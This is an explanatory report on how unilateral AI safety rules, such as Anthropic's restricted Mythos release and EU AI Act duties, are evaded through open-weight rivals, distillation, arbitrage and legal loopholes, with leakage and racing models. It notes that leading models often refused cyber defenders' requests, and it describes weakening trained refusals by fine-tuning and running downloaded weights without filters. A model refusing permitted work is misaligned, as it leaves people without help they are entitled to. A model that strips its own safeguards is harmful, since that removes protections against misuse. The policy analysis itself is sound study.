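# How far unilateral AI safety rules can be evaded by actors with other priorities

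## Unilateral safety rules and the ways around them

A unilateral AI safety rule is a safety restriction that one jurisdiction or developer adopts without matching commitments from others. Governments put such rules into law, and AI companies put them into access policies, terms of service and the training of their models. Each controls only some of the people who build and use AI, and the rest may go on doing what the rule restricts. Evasion means continuing a restricted activity beyond the rule's effect, whether lawfully or unlawfully.

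In April 2026, the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and build working attacks on them by itself. Anthropic gave access only to vetted organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that a general release would need safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of the model's cyber skills, and that no developer Anthropic knew of had built them.

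If the aim is to keep those skills from attackers, the rule can fail in several ways. A member of the programme could abuse its access. Customers could try to get similar help from Anthropic's public models. A competitor could train an equally capable model and sell it without the limit, or publish it for anyone to download. Anthropic's policy would not bind the competitor or the people who downloaded the model.

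Something close to the last of these happened within months. In August the Chinese company Z.ai presented its model GLM-5.3. According to Z.ai's own figures, which Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters, the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming security flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, a later restricted model from Anthropic. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, it scored only 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. Nobody had verified these results independently. Z.ai delayed publication for further safety work and then let anyone download the model. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models similar to Mythos Preview were now within reach of malicious actors.

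So if the rule was meant to keep such a tool from attackers permanently, it failed. But Fasano and colleagues also credit Glasswing's members with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during their head start. That count comes from Anthropic, the vulnerabilities have not necessarily been fixed, and nobody knows how many the same people would have found under a general release. Even so, the defenders were able to use the model for some months before the public had anything like it.

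### Rules made by states and rules made by developers

Courts and regulators enforce a state's rules, which can apply beyond its borders. An extraterritorial rule, such as the European Union's AI Act, binds foreign companies because people in the territory buy or use their products. Recital 22 of the Act, quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), extends the law to providers in other countries when they intend their system's output for use in the Union, partly to prevent circumvention.

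A developer's rule binds only that developer's models and the people who use them. The company enforces it with contracts, account checks and engineering, and can drop it at any time. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google has since limited its strongest model in a similar way. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI has done the same with a specialised cyber model. These rules are still unilateral, since each company can lift its own limit without asking the other two.

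Both kinds of rule can apply to the same product. AFP reports that in June 2026 the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to models the company had chosen to release.

### Weights, chips and safeguards

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the data. The amount of calculation this takes is called training compute and is measured in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Some laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies to a model.

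The calculation runs on specialised chips, which are physical goods that governments can restrict. Export controls are legal limits on sending goods, here mainly advanced AI chips, to certain countries or buyers. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing capacity.

Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning and distillation are cheaper ways to get a capable model. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further to change how it behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to write medical notes, and someone else might use the same process to weaken a model's refusals. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It needs only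 those outputs, so others can copy some of the capabilities a company paid to develop without stealing the model's weights.

What a rule's author can do later depends largely on who holds the model's weights. Users reach a hosted model only through its provider's servers, where the provider can monitor use and cut it off. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Developers train some safeguards against dangerous help into the model, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests, and build others around it, such as filters on questions and answers. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters and modify the trained refusals.

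According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses appear, control who has access and withdraw the model. AISI also sees real benefits, since an organisation can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to its own work and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change it.

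### Four routes around a rule

People who want a restricted activity to go on have four main routes:

- Regulatory arbitrage means lawfully arranging where or how to carry out an activity so that a stricter rule does not apply. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) expects companies to shop among the EU countries' regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes for testing AI products, if the national authorities treat them differently.
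- Foreign development means that somebody outside the rule's reach builds the technology. The Chinese security firm 360 claimed in June 2026, without independent verification, that its vulnerability-finding system had matched Mythos, as Baptista and Chen report.
- Open-weight release puts the model on computers that the rule's author cannot see. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used GLM-5.3 after publishing the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).
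- Misuse of a hosted model means that a customer uses a service for something its provider forbids. OpenAI says that such attempts are increasing, some of them by groups that want to distil its models, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports.

One actor can use several routes at once. GLM-5.3 was developed abroad and released with open weights, and a group that distils a hosted model may use the result in a competing foreign model.

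The ways around a rule also differ in legality. A company that picks the most convenient sandbox obeys every rule that applies to it. A buyer who smuggles controlled chips breaks the law, and a customer who lies to pass a provider's identity check at least breaks a contract. Z.ai did neither when it published GLM-5.3, a rival to Mythos. Anthropic's restriction bound only Anthropic and its customers, and Z.ai had never agreed to it. Z.ai might well have trained GLM-5.3 even if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone. Much of what people call evasion is likewise activity that the rule never covered.

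Each way around a rule has a different remedy. A legislature can close a gap in the law's text, and prosecutors or providers can pursue a breach. Conduct that the rule never covered calls for a wider rule or an agreement with another party.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* uses the word "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion, for conduct that is hard to classify as either. One of its examples is a company that processes copyrighted works outside the EU to limit how far the AI Act applies to it, although the finished model may still affect the EU market. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who describe AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, point out that a regulator faced with evasion may either extend the law's reach or tolerate the evasion, and that some countries will choose to tolerate it to avoid conflict.

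### What a bypassed rule may still achieve

It is more useful to ask how a safety rule changed the scale, cost and timing of an activity, and the chance of tracing the people behind it, than whether anyone bypassed the rule. Suppose a website that hosts open-weight models takes down a dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues observe that this is a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, while motivated ones can still find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. One surviving copy is enough to count the rule as bypassed, whether ten people or ten thousand go on using the model.

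Scale is the amount of the restricted activity that happens, compared with the amount that would have happened without the rule. The second amount is difficult to estimate because nobody observes it. Economists also use the leakage rate, which is the rise in activity outside a rule's reach divided by the fall in activity inside it. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar comparison for new open-weight models. They call it marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. They warn that small additions can build up over successive releases, so the total could keep growing even if each developer is right that its own model changes little. How much scale matters depends on the harm. Halving the number of frauds is a large gain, but even one evader may be too many if the harm is a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

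Evading a rule can take money, skill and equipment, and can mean settling for a worse substitute. Lancieri and colleagues think companies are more likely to comply when evasion costs them more than compliance does, so most companies can end up following a rule even if a few are willing to bear the cost of evading it. But evasion sometimes saves money. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted Anthropic model, with GLM-5.2, the open-weight predecessor of GLM-5.3, on cyber tasks that both solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, a task cost $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. A user whom Anthropic turned away would therefore have saved money by switching to GLM-5.2 for work it could do.

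Delay is the time before the activity resumes beyond the rule's reach. One guide to it is the capability lag, the time between the release of a leading model and the release of an open-weight or foreign model that measures as equally capable. On cyber tasks, AISI put this lag at 4 to 7 months for the leading open-weight models of mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar in cyber capability to Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI later estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the US frontier, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

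The rule should not be credited with the whole lag, since Z.ai would probably have trailed Anthropic anyway. By withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic made the lag useful, because attackers would have had much less reason to wait for a Chinese model if Anthropic had sold its own to everyone in April. The value of those months depends on how many flaws people repaired in them.

Traceability is the chance of identifying whoever carried out a restricted activity, and so of stopping or punishing them. Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for security professionals, relies on identity verification and monitoring, according to IT Brief New Zealand. A member who abuses it therefore leaves a name and a record, while someone who runs downloaded weights on a private machine does not have to leave either. A rule can also do well on one measure and badly on another, since a provider that refuses more requests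 may reduce misuse of its own service but send some users to models that nobody monitors.

### Whose priorities

People other than criminals also use these routes. Profit is a common motive, and Shao reports a Gartner forecast that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the previous year's figure. National advantage is another motive. Lancieri and colleagues read the US executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several earlier AI safety measures, as a signal of light regulation that may draw companies away from stricter countries. Others want freedom to do research and defend their own systems. Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed providers should not control them. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes regulated companies that shift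 their work across organisational or national boundaries as rational and "not pathological".

Evasion of a safety rule does not show that the rule was right or the evader wrong. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models, was investigating a break-in to its own systems by OpenAI's agents. The safeguards on leading US models blocked the help it wanted, Axios reports, so it used GLM-5.2. Many other defenders had also found that leading models often refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The motives of a rule's author are also open to question. Schneier, in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the restricted launch "very much a PR play". Publicity and caution could both have been reasons for it, and the later arrival of GLM-5.3 does not show which mattered more.

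Companies also use the prospect of evasion as an argument against having rules at all. OpenAI has warned that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) replies that this misdescribes the main rival, China, which has had binding rules on generative AI since July 2023 and whose mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE-Bot, by roughly six months. This is a fair answer to the view that China has no AI regulation, but a company might still find a third country with looser rules than China or the United States.

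## What formal models predict about leakage and delay

When OpenAI warns that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, it is predicting a high leakage rate. Suppose a country's restrictions reduce an AI activity there by 100 units, and companies elsewhere pick up 30 of those units. The leakage rate is 30 ÷ 100, or 30%, and the world total falls by 70 units.

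A rule that cuts covered activity by C, with a leakage rate of L, cuts the total by C × (1 − L). At a rate of 100%, the total stays the same because the activity has only moved. The rate is negative when people outside the rule's reach cut back too.

Both changes are relative to what would have happened without the rule. If foreign activity was going to grow by 25 units anyway, the rule caused only 5 of the 30, and leakage is 5%. In an industry that grows as fast as AI, ordinary foreign growth is easy to mistake for leakage.

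### Estimates from carbon pricing

The best-studied comparison comes from climate policy. When a country makes companies pay for their carbon emissions, their costs rise, and some production may move to countries that do not. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed 64 studies of schemes in which companies trade a limited number of emission permits. Across 25 studies that used economic models to estimate this leakage in advance, the estimates ranged from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of about 27%. On average, the modelled schemes kept nearly three quarters of their effect, but the range is too wide for that average to be a reliable guide to any particular scheme.

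Emissions rules cause leakage when regulated companies lose sales and investment to foreign competitors. Those companies also burn less fuel, which lowers its world price and leads others to burn more. Cleaner technology can have the opposite effect by spreading abroad and reducing emissions there. AI rules could plausibly have a version of each effect. Customers may switch to an unregulated developer, chips that a restricted company does not buy may go to someone else, and a safety technique developed to satisfy a strict law may prove useful to developers outside it.

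Chen and colleagues found that the estimated leakage rate falls by about 4.7 percentage points for every additional 10% of world emissions a scheme covers. Border tariffs or subsidies for domestic output lower it by about 9 points.

Studies of what companies actually did find that some moved investment in response to the EU's scheme and China's pilot schemes, but the results for trade in goods are mixed. In *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Misch and Wingender (2021) suggest that earlier studies found little leakage partly because carbon prices had hardly varied. They instead used energy prices, which vary more, across 38 countries and 21 sectors from 2005 to 2015. When a sector's energy price rose by 10%, its emissions fell by about 5% and the carbon in its exports by about 3%, while the carbon in imports did not change measurably. They conclude that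 leakage depends on a country's size and openness to trade, and could be larger than earlier estimates.

We cannot infer the likely leakage of an AI rule from these figures. A steelworks is expensive to move, while anyone can copy a published model, which should make AI activity leak more easily. But training a leading model takes chips and specialists that few places have. The harm can also differ, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so each tonne avoided is a gain, whereas for some AI harms, reducing the total may achieve very little.

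### When one release is enough

Any reduction in online fraud helps, as with carbon emissions. A model that could help people build a mass-casualty weapon is different if its developer publishes the weights, because after the first release it matters much less how many other developers do the same.

Suppose n developers could each release such a model, each does so with probability p, and their decisions are independent. The chance that any one developer holds back is 1 − p, so the chance that they all do is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one release is therefore

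1 − (1 − p)^n

With ten developers and p = 0.05, the chance that at least one releases is 40.1%. If one of them adopts a perfectly effective rule against release, nine remain and the chance falls by about 3 percentage points, to 37.0%.

Leakage in this example is zero, because no other actor became more likely to release anything. The expected number of releases fell by a tenth, from 0.5 to 0.45. The rule was fully effective by the measure economists use for carbon leakage, but the chance of at least one release is still above one in three.

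The gain from one abstention is p × (1 − p)^(n − 1), so it shrinks as the number of developers grows. At 5% each, it is 4.75 percentage points with two developers and 0.4 with fifty. The gain is larger if the abstaining developer was the most likely to release. If one of the ten has a 30% chance of release and the others have 5%, its abstention lowers the total from 56% to 37%. A weaker rule that everyone adopts can also reduce the total more than one typical developer abstaining. If all ten adopted a standard that halved each one's chance to 2.5%, the total would fall from 40% to 22%.

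If p is an annual probability, the same calculation gives the delay. With ten developers, the first release arrives after about 2.5 years on average. With nine, it arrives after about 2.7 years, so one developer's abstention delays the first release by roughly two and a half months.

How much one developer's abstention helps depends on how independent the developers' decisions are. If all ten rely on the same flawed safety test, they may all release or all hold back together. In the extreme case, where their decisions always match, the chance of a release is 5% with either ten developers or nine, so one abstention does not lower it.

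*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the same formula to explain how harmful steps can happen even when everybody means well. In its model, several people could each take some step, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each wants to do so only if it would benefit the world. Nobody knows the step's true value, so each person makes an estimate, which may be too high or too low, and acts if it is above zero. The decision therefore depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is likely to exceed the true value by more in a larger group.

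The effect is strong even in small groups. Suppose a step is harmful, and its true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the errors people make in judging it, roughly the size of a typical mistake. If the errors follow a normal curve, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the step worthwhile. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

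Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good, that errors are independent, that an action has the same value whoever takes it, and that one person can carry it out alone. AI developers only partly fit these assumptions. They read much of the same research and may run similar tests, so their errors probably overlap, which makes the unilateralist's curse weaker than in the model. But a company that profits from a release can go ahead without misjudging the danger, which makes a release more likely.

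Bostrom and colleagues propose that people who could each take a step alone should hold back more than their own judgement suggests, for example by asking whether a majority of those able to act would approve. Someone who shares the aim but has been too optimistic has good reason to follow this advice, but a developer that mainly wants market share does not. Obeying national law does not help much either. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the problem reappears between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of the step is the most likely to allow it.

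The unilateralist's curse does damage only if the step is harmful, since one optimist is also enough to bring about a beneficial step. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may have gained from people who defied their peers, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Z.ai could make a similar case for publishing GLM-5.3, and the formula cannot be used to determine whether Z.ai would be right.

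### Racing

So far each developer's chance of causing harm has been fixed. In a race, that chance depends on what the others do, so one team's restraint can change another team's behaviour.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

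Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. The cost is that it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. Teams go on cutting safety until gain and cost are equal:

s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

In this model, each of n teams chooses a safety level s = μ/(ne), or full safety (s = 1) if that comes to more than 1. Here μ is the importance of capability relative to risk-taking in winning the race, and e is the enmity between teams. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity is halved, two teams choose full safety, and the chance of disaster with five teams falls to 60%.

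Information tends to make matters worse. For μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to keep up, and so does a leader that sees a close rival behind it. This complicates safety policy, because published tests of a model's dangers can also show competitors how far ahead its developer is.

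Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a team that adopts a safety rule alone, but their model can be used to work out what would happen. Take two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, again with no information about capabilities, and let one of them commit to s = 1. Its rival now wins with probability 1 − s²/2, where s is the rival's own safety level. The rival's expected payoff is s × (1 − s²/2), which is highest at about s = 0.82. The rival becomes more careful because it no longer has to take as many risks to win. It wins two races in three, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. The committed team wins less often than before, but its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33 because its AI is safe when it wins.

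With five teams, the same commitment reduces the risk much less. The committed team almost never wins, the other four keep racing one another, and the chance of disaster falls only from 80% to about 75%.

These results assume a rival that believes the commitment and fears a disaster. If the rival in the two-team race instead ignores safety and always chooses s = 0, a team that commits to full safety always loses, and disaster is certain. If that team lowers its safety to a third, it wins two races in nine, and the chance of disaster falls to about 93%. Restraint against such a rival therefore makes disaster slightly more likely, though the risk is very high either way.

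### How a capability spreads, and what delay is worth

The race model stops when one team wins. In practice, other developers reach the same capability later, partly because training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to label images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips delivered more calculation per dollar and better algorithms needed less calculation for the same result.

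Cheaper training has an access effect, where more people can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, where the same budget buys a better model. Pilz and colleagues took both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applies them to training data. Together, the two effects explain how a capability can spread while the leaders stay ahead. A company with a huge budget reaches a dangerous capability first. A smaller company can afford it some time later, and eventually an individual can, but by then the big company has something stronger.

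That lead may help with defence, since a stronger model can find security flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. But Pilz and colleagues caution that if performance approaches a ceiling, the leaders stop improving and others catch up. They add that in some fields, possibly including biotechnology, even a much better model may be unable to undo the harm a weaker one makes possible.

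In the image example, the training cost fell 200-fold in four years, which is a halving about every six months. At that pace, a capability that first cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million after about three and a half years. Other capabilities may not follow the same curve, and anyone who can download or steal a finished model does not have to wait for training costs to fall. AISI measured a lag of only 4 to 7 months for open-weight models on cyber tasks.

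Pilz and colleagues argue that society's protection depends on the time between a leader's discovery of a harmful capability and its spread to malicious people. Simple arithmetic shows how a rule that only adds to this time can prevent harm. Suppose that a capability would do H units of harm a month if attackers had it today. Defenders are already repairing the weaknesses it exploits, at a steady pace, and will finish in R months. After t months the monthly harm would be H × (1 − t/R), and without a rule the total comes to H × R/2. A rule that keeps the capability from attackers for D months removes the harm of those months. The share of the total it prevents is

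2D/R − (D/R)²

If the repairs take a year, a three-month delay prevents 44% of the harm and a six-month delay prevents 75%. The early months of delay prevent the most harm because that is when the most weaknesses are open.

If defenders start work only when the attacks begin, a delay of D months postpones the harm by D months without reducing it. This is why it mattered that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders while withholding it from everyone else.

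Delay also postpones a capability's benefits. If those benefits are worth a quarter of H each month and repairs take a year, the best delay is nine months, because after that the monthly benefit exceeds the remaining monthly harm. A developer acting alone may not have that choice, because its restraint protects people only until someone else releases something equivalent.

### "Others will do it anyway"

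People who oppose unilateral rules often argue that if we restrain ourselves, others will do it anyway. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Somebody outside the rule can soon build the same thing.
2. They will build it, and take the same risks, whatever we do.
3. Their version will do at least as much harm as ours would have done.
4. Restraint costs us money, influence or security.

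If all four are true, a unilateral rule is pure loss. Somebody else can often build the same thing soon, as GLM-5.3 showed, but even a short delay has value if defenders use it.

It is less clear that others will behave the same whatever we do. In the two-team race, a rival that feared disaster became more careful when the other team showed restraint, and restraint backfired only when the rival ignored safety. The argument is therefore strongest when the rival is reckless, and fairly strong in a crowded field, where one team's restraint hardly affects the rest.

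The premise about equal harm amounts to a leakage rate of at least 100%. That may be right for a published model that could help build a weapon, since one such model is enough. It is much less likely to be right for fraud, because some would-be fraudsters will give up or make do with a worse tool.

Politicians often put the argument in terms of national rivalry. US Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to outrace it in innovation, without European-style regulation. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, replies to this view in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He sums it up as "win first, tidy up later" and says it depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained by dropping safety rules will last, that the rules slow developers down enough to matter, and that winning the race makes a country safer on balance.

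Abiri cites Chatbot Arena, a ranking of AI models, as evidence on whether a lead lasts. The best US model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. CAISI's later estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind also suggests that leads are short.

Abiri's evidence that safety rules cause little delay is weaker. He notes that a British regulatory sandbox for financial products cut the time firms needed for authorisation by 40%, and that the median US review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Both cases compare good regulation with bad, so they do not show that a regulated developer is as fast as an unregulated one. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can be expensive, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised US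 banks' costs by over $50 billion a year.

Abiri argues that speed does not bring security, because a country that races without safeguards soon hands its adversaries the same dangerous tools. This follows if leads are short. Fast diffusion is a good reason not to give up safety rules for a lead that will vanish in months, but it also suggests that others will soon have whatever we decline to build. His argument is therefore strong against a government that wants to drop its rules in order to win, and weaker against someone who says the rules will not keep the technology out of the world.

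He also cites a game-theoretic study of the US, the EU, the UK, Russia and China, in which minimal regulation never gave consumers the best outcome, and strict regulation gave them the best outcome when foreign competition was intense. This contradicts the usual claim that competition makes strict rules impractical, although consumer welfare is different from the risk of a catastrophe.

### When strict rules spread

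A large market can also produce negative leakage, because companies may follow its rules everywhere they sell. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them.

Whether a company follows a strict market's rules everywhere depends on the cost of selling different versions in different places. Suppose a company earns $200 million a year in a strict market, where compliance would cost it $50 million. A separate version for the rest of the world would cost another $30 million. If selling the strict version elsewhere would lose the company only $20 million in sales, it will sell that version everywhere. If the loss would be $100 million, it will pay for two versions, and people elsewhere will get no extra protection. If compliance cost more than $200 million,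 the company would leave the strict market.

For AI, this suggests that rules on how developers train a model are more likely to spread than rules on what it may answer. A company can fairly cheaply switch a filter on in one country and off in another, but it will not want to train a leading model twice. The Brussels effect also does not apply to a developer with no interest in selling to the strict market.

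In Lancieri and colleagues' model of a game between governments and companies, companies can also respond to stricter enforcement by leaving the market. A country may therefore end up with no rules, general compliance, partial evasion, or a market that some companies have left.

Lancieri and colleagues see four possible results when many governments regulate at once. Countries may keep different rules and tolerate some evasion, or they may agree on common ones. One powerful jurisdiction may set the standard for everybody, as in the Brussels effect. Or each country may insist on full control, so companies have to build separate products or give up some markets.

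They think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term, because governments see AI as a matter of national power and economic independence. They expect countries to insist on their own rules for things such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate where they clearly benefit. This is a judgement about politics in 2025, and the game does not assign probabilities to its outcomes.

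Countries can also take a middle course between acting alone and reaching a worldwide agreement. Lancieri argues in *AI regulation* (2025) that countries with similar interests may form clubs with common rules, although the high stakes also push them towards isolation. Research on carbon suggests that a club's effectiveness depends heavily on which countries join. In one simulation that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% when China joined the EU's effort, because so much of the displaced production would otherwise have gone to China.

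## Legal texts and release records: do companies move or withhold models?

The European Union's AI Act still applies to a company that moves abroad if it keeps selling to Europeans. Article 2 covers every provider that puts an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, wherever it has its offices. A general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, can do many kinds of task, and a system is a finished AI product, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The Act also covers foreign companies that supply or operate an AI system if somebody uses the system's output in the Union.

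To prevent circumvention, lawmakers made the Act cover output from AI systems run abroad. In an example from Recital 22, a company in the Union hires a foreign one to do a job with a high-risk system, which is the Act's term for AI in fields such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. The foreign company receives data from Europe, runs the system on its own computers and sends back the results. The Act applies even though nobody has sold or run the system in the Union.

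Article 2 applies if people use the output in the Union, but the recital is slightly narrower and refers to output intended for use there. A foreign company whose output reached Europe without its knowledge could therefore argue that it has no duties, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

Since the duties depend on having European customers, a company can escape them without moving by giving up those customers. Keeping a model for internal use may not be enough to escape them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is on the market if the company relies on it for a service it sells to others, or if its internal use affects the rights of people in the Union.

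The same FAQ counts a download as a way of placing a model on the market, so the Act covers a Chinese company that offers its weights to Europeans, but enforcing it is harder. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes Chinese open-source models as more impervious to Western regulators. A company with no European office or revenue has little to fear from a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic have much more to lose in Europe. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked both companies for the number of safety incidents they had experienced, where these affected the EU, and what they had changed in response.

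The Commission gained these powers only recently. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could fine their providers only from 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys.

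### Obeying the letter of the law

A company that wants to keep its European customers can look for gaps in the Act's wording. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add as much as 17% to development costs. This expense gives companies a reason to avoid the rules, and fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue give them a reason to do so lawfully.

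*Red Teaming AI Policy* sorts the possible manoeuvres by whether they target the Act's scope, its exemptions, or the categories that determine how strict the duties are. It includes only conduct that complies with the letter of the Act, goes against its purpose, and makes economic sense.

A company can try to get outside the law's scope by putting a person between the AI and the European customer. Suppose a recruitment agency in Singapore uses AI to rank applicants for a job in Berlin. If it sent the ranking to the employer, the employer would be using the AI's output in the Union. Instead, a member of staff reads the ranking and emails the employer a recommendation in her own words. The agency can then argue that only a human judgement reached Europe. If she nearly always follows the ranking, the applicants still face the same risk of an unfair result.

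This kind of argument has precedents. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. But courts do not always accept such arguments. Google once claimed that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because it had processed people's photographs on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from within the state.

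Companies could also use the exemption for scientific research to evade the Act, which does not apply to AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for research. Suppose that a company's research division builds a medical model and publishes nothing about it. Two years later, the product team uses the researchers' dataset to train a commercial diagnostic tool. The tool has to comply with the Act, but some of the work behind it was exempt. *Red Teaming AI Policy* compares this kind of conduct to Japan's use of a research exemption from whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

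A company can also accept that the Act applies but aim for a category with lighter duties. A program made for grading exams would be high-risk because education is on the Act's list. If the developer sells a general assistant and mentions schools as one of its uses, it may face only the duties for general-purpose models, even if teachers use the assistant to grade exams.

It is not known how often companies do any of this. *Red Teaming AI Policy* found little documentation of it in 2025 and relied largely on precedents from other fields of law. Companies have had little reason to try the recruitment or grading manoeuvre yet, because the high-risk duties it would avoid do not apply until December 2027.

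### Compute thresholds and open-source exemptions

The rules on general-purpose models already apply, and several depend on a number or a licence that the developer controls. California has similar rules in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026.

| Boundary | What a developer avoids | What limits the gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU: 10^23 FLOP of training compute | Duties for general-purpose models | A smaller model still counts if it is versatile enough |
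| EU: 10^25 FLOP | Extra duties for models with systemic risk | The Commission can designate a smaller model |
| EU: modification using up to a third of the original model's compute | A provider's duties for the modified model | None based on what the modification does |
| EU: free and open-source licence | Some documentation, and an EU representative for foreign providers | The exemption ends if the model has systemic risk |
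| California: 10^26 FLOP | Duties for frontier developers | Later fine-tuning counts towards the total |
| California: $500 million in annual revenue | Further duties for large frontier developers | Revenue of affiliated companies counts |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lower EU figure at roughly the compute that developers typically use to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The figure is only indicative, and the Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition of a general-purpose AI model even if its training took ten times as much compute.

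The Act uses the term "systemic risk" for risks that come from the most advanced models and could have a significant effect across the Union. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They can show compliance by following a Code of Practice. Meta declined to sign the code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that the company must therefore show compliance in another way.

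A developer may be able to stay below 10^25 FLOP without building a weaker model. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability, a model that would have taken 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP takes only 0.8 × 10^25. *Red Teaming AI Policy* mentions that a developer could also distil a large model into a smaller one that performs nearly as well, or spread the training across so many devices that the total becomes hard to measure.

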